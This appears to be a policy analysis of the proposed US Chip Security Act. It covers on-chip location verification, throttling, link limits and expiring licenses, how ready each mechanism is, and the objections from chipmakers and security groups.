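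A regulator might prefer to slow a chip rather than shut it down. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated ways to slow an Nvidia A100 by restricting its memory system. They wanted to restrain a dangerous AI system rather than enforce export rules. Cutting one shared memory cache to an eighth of its capacity reduced performance by up to 80% when a language model was processing a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was generating the answer. Delaying access to the cache mainly slowed answer generation instead. The additions would be tiny for a modern chip, but they require new hardware and so far exist only in simulation.

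Limits on links between chips would restrict the size of a cluster. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data quickly, so RAND proposed a "fixed set" of chips that communicate at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips could still answer users' questions because text needs little bandwidth. If a chip failed, a lawful operator would have trouble replacing it because the new chip would not belong to the set. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss an adjustable cap, which an authority could raise for an approved customer.

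Better training methods are weakening this approach. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues expect such methods to affect licenses and location checks less.

For geofencing, the chip might estimate its location and stop working if it cannot confirm that it is in an approved area, or the issuer might withhold the chip's next license. Slow internet traffic makes a chip look farther away than it is, so a lawful data center near a restricted country's border could fail the check. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links for places that need greater accuracy.

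### How ready are they?

Ansari rates each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a production system or working prototype exists, and "near-term" if engineers could build it without fundamental research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and it is "speculative" if it is only a concept.

| Safeguard | Already in current chips | What it would need | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
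|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper prevention | Keys, signed firmware, secure boot | Firmware for better checks; new or added hardware for enclosures | Near-term for attestation using existing features; requires R&D to withstand governments |
| Counting operations | Performance counters | Possibly only firmware for signed records; new hardware for secure meters | Requires R&D |
| Classifying workloads | Power and usage measurements | Software | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
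| Re-running computation | No dedicated feature | Firmware or software to save snapshots; a trusted place to re-run them | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licenses | Secure boot and counters | Firmware for an early version; new hardware for embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links | Fast links, but no enforced limit | New chip features, or controls on network equipment | Speculative on the chip; near-term outside it |
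| Geofencing | Keys for location checks | Firmware for a basic version; stronger hardware to resist tampering | Requires R&D; location checks alone are near-term |

O'Gara and colleagues (2025) favor firmware updates and additions to existing equipment because major changes to chip designs could take years to reach production. Petrie and colleagues (2025) are confident that some form of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

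In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could add adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years if they made a serious effort. More than two years later, Ansari still considered most of the stronger mechanisms to be at the research stage. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier AI. The first period matters more for exporters because the bill would apply to chips as they are shipped, but smugglers could keep using older chips without the safeguards.

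Retrofitting existing hardware could make the safeguards available sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that also acts as the guarantee processor. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. An added part is easier to disconnect than one built into the chip, so a retrofit would probably need its own secure enclosure.

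## What do chipmakers and other critics object to, and how do supporters answer?

Most published objections concern location verification, the part of the bill that would take effect first. Several are stronger against the secondary mechanisms, because a mechanism that can restrict a chip does more damage when it fails than one that only reports the chip's location.

One early objection, that there was no smuggling to stop, no longer holds. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But in a closed House session on December 1, 2026, Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*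 (2026). Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintains that Nvidia itself complied with the export controls. The remaining dispute is over whether the bill's remedies would work and what they would cost.

### Are the mechanisms feasible?

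The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, came out against the bill in early March 2026. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejects "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The 2026 drafts would let Commerce accept audits instead, so the objection matters most for the secondary mechanisms and for ping-based location checks, if Commerce chooses them.

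Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which summarizes the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. The quotation is Foster's recollection of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass.

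Some public evidence suggests that location checks are feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and reports that working prototypes run on H100 chips. The group also says that adding a location check would be a small change because chips already send out data on their temperature and power use. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centers. Google's task is easier, however, because it controls the buildings and has no reason to falsify its chips' locations.

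Nvidia also has its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as an optional program that uses the chips' confidential computing features and can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as a way for data center operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power on its chips) outside the United States. Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, described the wider overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

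Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, which shows that such software can run at a fair scale. That is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers moved to China in 2024 and 2025, by the estimate Tavenner cites. The tool also depends on the customer to run it. An honest customer can prove compliance by using it to show BIS auditors where the chips are, but a smuggler would not run it, and nobody would notice the missing reports unless someone kept a list of the chips that should be reporting.

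In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared methods of checking chips' locations by whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily regulators can repeat them. Pings backed by physical inspections came out best, ahead of inventory tools and video inspections. CSET concluded that such a system was feasible at a "non-trivial" cost, and that it would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET also found "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have had too little attention.

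Two of CSET's recommendations are relevant to Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and to be responsible for reporting chips that are somewhere else. It also recommends that an outside party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as its own managed service and earns money from the customers it would be checking.

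IAPS thought a software scheme for checking chips' locations would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the servers alone at up to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in servers at issue in the Super Micro case. Server costs are therefore a weak reason to reject location checks, although exporters would also have to pay staff to investigate chips that fail them.

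According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, technology and semiconductor trade associations have asked in a letter that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. One way around this is CSET's proposal to let each company choose its own form of location verification at first and have BIS decide after a testing period whether to mandate one.

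None of this shows that the secondary mechanisms are feasible. Foster was describing tracking measures, and CSET studied only location verification. The closest evidence is in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), which describes a Fleet Intelligence feature that uses cryptography to verify a chip's integrity. This is useful for attestation, but it does not show that a chip can withstand an owner who attacks its hardware. It is still fair to call tamper-proof enclosures, secure workload meters and expiring licenses untested.

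In the second stage, Commerce would have to study feasibility before requiring anything, which is close to what the industry is asking for. The SIA's complaint about "rushing to legislate" unproven features therefore doesn't apply well to this stage.

### Would the safeguards make chips easier to attack?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes government backdoors in encryption, objects to both stages. It argues that because chipmakers sell the same chips at home and abroad, an attacker who found a flaw in the location check could learn where American agencies, companies and the military keep their chips. If the chips also carried a kill switch, a flaw could let the attacker shut them down, along with any hospital or power system that relied on them and had no backup. The Center adds that older chips would keep flaws that manufacturers had fixed in newer ones. Nvidia took a similar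 position in its August 2025 statement against backdoors and kill switches.

The June 2026 text excludes chips inside the United States, which partly answers this objection. A software location check could be left out of domestic chips or switched off. But a manufacturer would be reluctant to design and produce two versions of the same processor, so hardware off-switches or secure meters built for export would probably end up in American data centers too.

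The Center cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support for it faded.

The researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep the government out. The Center wrongly describes it as a way for outsiders to get in through the backdoor. Each message carried a field that let officials recover the encryption key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected this field from forgery. A user could try about 65,000 random fields, find one that passed, and then send encrypted messages that the government could not read. The Clipper chip is therefore a better warning about evasion than about break-ins. The lesson for the Chip Security Act is that an easy trick, once published,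 can defeat a safeguard on every chip at once.

Supporters cite two safeguards in reply to the security objection. Commerce must look for new vulnerabilities in its study before it recommends any secondary mechanism. According to CSIS, the Secretary must also ensure that mandated mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities. This second safeguard is stronger, but the rule of construction on cybersecurity in the June 2026 text does not go that far. The May 2025 bill also required the security review only for the second stage, not for location checks.

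Supporters also reply that reporting a location is much less intrusive than disabling a chip. A ping gives a rough distance and reveals nothing about the data the chip is processing. An attacker who compromised the system might learn which country a chip is in, or make it appear to be somewhere else, but could not stop it from working. This is a good defense of the first stage, but it doesn't apply to kill switches or expiring licenses, which are meant to stop the chip. With licenses, an attacker might not need to find a flaw in the chip, because blocking the renewal messages for long enough would also disable it.

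In a comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a reader named David Leppik wrote that remote management technology would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely in a Chinese data center that blocks outside connections. Commerce would face the same choice with any remote safeguard. If chips keep running when they lose contact, a smuggler can evade the safeguard by disconnecting them from the internet, but making them stop would expose lawful users to outages and attacks.

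The Center's other objections are in tension with each other. Like the critics CSIS describes, it argues that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* agrees and concludes that interpreting the location data would take vast infrastructure and international cooperation. Workload verification is meant to supply some of the missing context, but the Center also opposes adding further mechanisms. It may be right about both, in which case it would be better to check customers more carefully than to change the chips.

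### Would buyers turn to foreign chips?

The commercial objection is that foreign buyers will not trust chips subject to US government control. The SIA warns of damage to "global trust in American semiconductor technologies", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones, though it doesn't estimate the sales at risk. The Center also argues that extra components and processing would make chips slower and more power-hungry, and so less attractive to buyers. The concern about power and speed applies mostly to secondary mechanisms, since a location check sends only an occasional message.

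DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* concedes that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify the location of their chips. It objects to a government mandate, which it says would give the impression that US control over American AI technology is deepening. By this reasoning, buyers might accept Fleet Intelligence as a condition of sale from Nvidia but resent the same software if Congress required it. Some might, but a buyer who fears the US government has little reason to find Nvidia's version reassuring, because the company says its records are for BIS audits.

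In 2025 China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained backdoors that could give the United States access, which Nvidia vehemently denied, according to The Decoder. Critics can cite this as a preview of how foreign governments would react to a mandate. But the suspicion arose without a mandate, so rejecting the bill would not remove it. China is also an unusual customer, because US export controls exist to keep the best chips away from it. The reactions of buyers in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf states would be better evidence of what the bill might cost American companies.

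Many of these buyers may have to choose between a chip with a location check and a long wait for a license. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the new rules risk "vilifying an entire region" and slow down customers who have already passed background checks. But he said the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help get those customers approved.

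Six companies supported the bill in a letter on June 18, 2026, in the hope that better verification will lead to faster export approvals (NBC News, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, 2026). Kip Levin, chief executive of GeoComply, which signed the letter, said better verification would give policymakers "the confidence to approve larger deals and broader exports".

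GeoComply sells location checks to companies such as Amazon Prime Video and FanDuel, which must restrict their services to approved areas. It has also promoted the technology for AI chips in ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. NBC News noted that GeoComply and two other signers, Multibeam and Fortaegis, would probably benefit from new security requirements. All three sell this kind of technology, so the letter is not evidence that chipmakers want the bill. Rudometkin's comment is more telling because his company would bear the inconvenience.

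The bill doesn't guarantee faster approvals, so exporters would have to meet its requirement without being sure of a benefit.

Trust is a bigger problem for the second stage. A buyer may tolerate a check on which country its chips are in, but it has more to lose if a foreign government can slow the chips down or switch them off during a trade dispute. The rule of construction on kill switches offers buyers limited reassurance because it does not prohibit such switches. Commerce's study could unsettle buyers even if it led to no requirements, because its unclassified report might discuss ways to disable chips they were about to order.

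### Is the bill too weak?

Other critics think the bill requires too little and would take effect too slowly. In *Chip Wall*, a law journal note, Shao (2026) argues that the bill is ambiguously worded and lacks enforcement mechanisms, yet could still harm the American chip industry. Redrafting has pushed back deadlines. Under the July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee, exporters would have to report diverted chips starting a year after enactment instead of 180 days. Under the June 2026 text, buyers could wait up to four years for secondary safeguards, and Commerce would not have to require any.

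How much this matters depends on how Commerce would use its discretion, and its recent record is mixed. After Huang's House interview, Meeks asked why the administration "did not adopt new rules to curb chip smuggling". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating over chip smuggling. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 without receiving a formal warning. But the November 2026 license rules show that Commerce can impose broad restrictions without waiting for Congress.

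Supporters can defend the slow timetable on technical grounds, since new hardware takes years to design and a hasty mandate would confirm the Semiconductor Industry Association's objections. But those grounds don't justify changing "shall" to "may", which leaves Commerce free to ignore its own findings. A longer deadline would give engineers time to finish a safeguard, while the change in wording would not help them.

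Foster seems unwilling to leave the matter to Commerce. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, which a system would verify before the chips could connect. The bill would write one of the secondary mechanisms into law. The feasibility and security objections would apply most strongly to this bill, because Ansari still rates expiring licenses as needing research and development.
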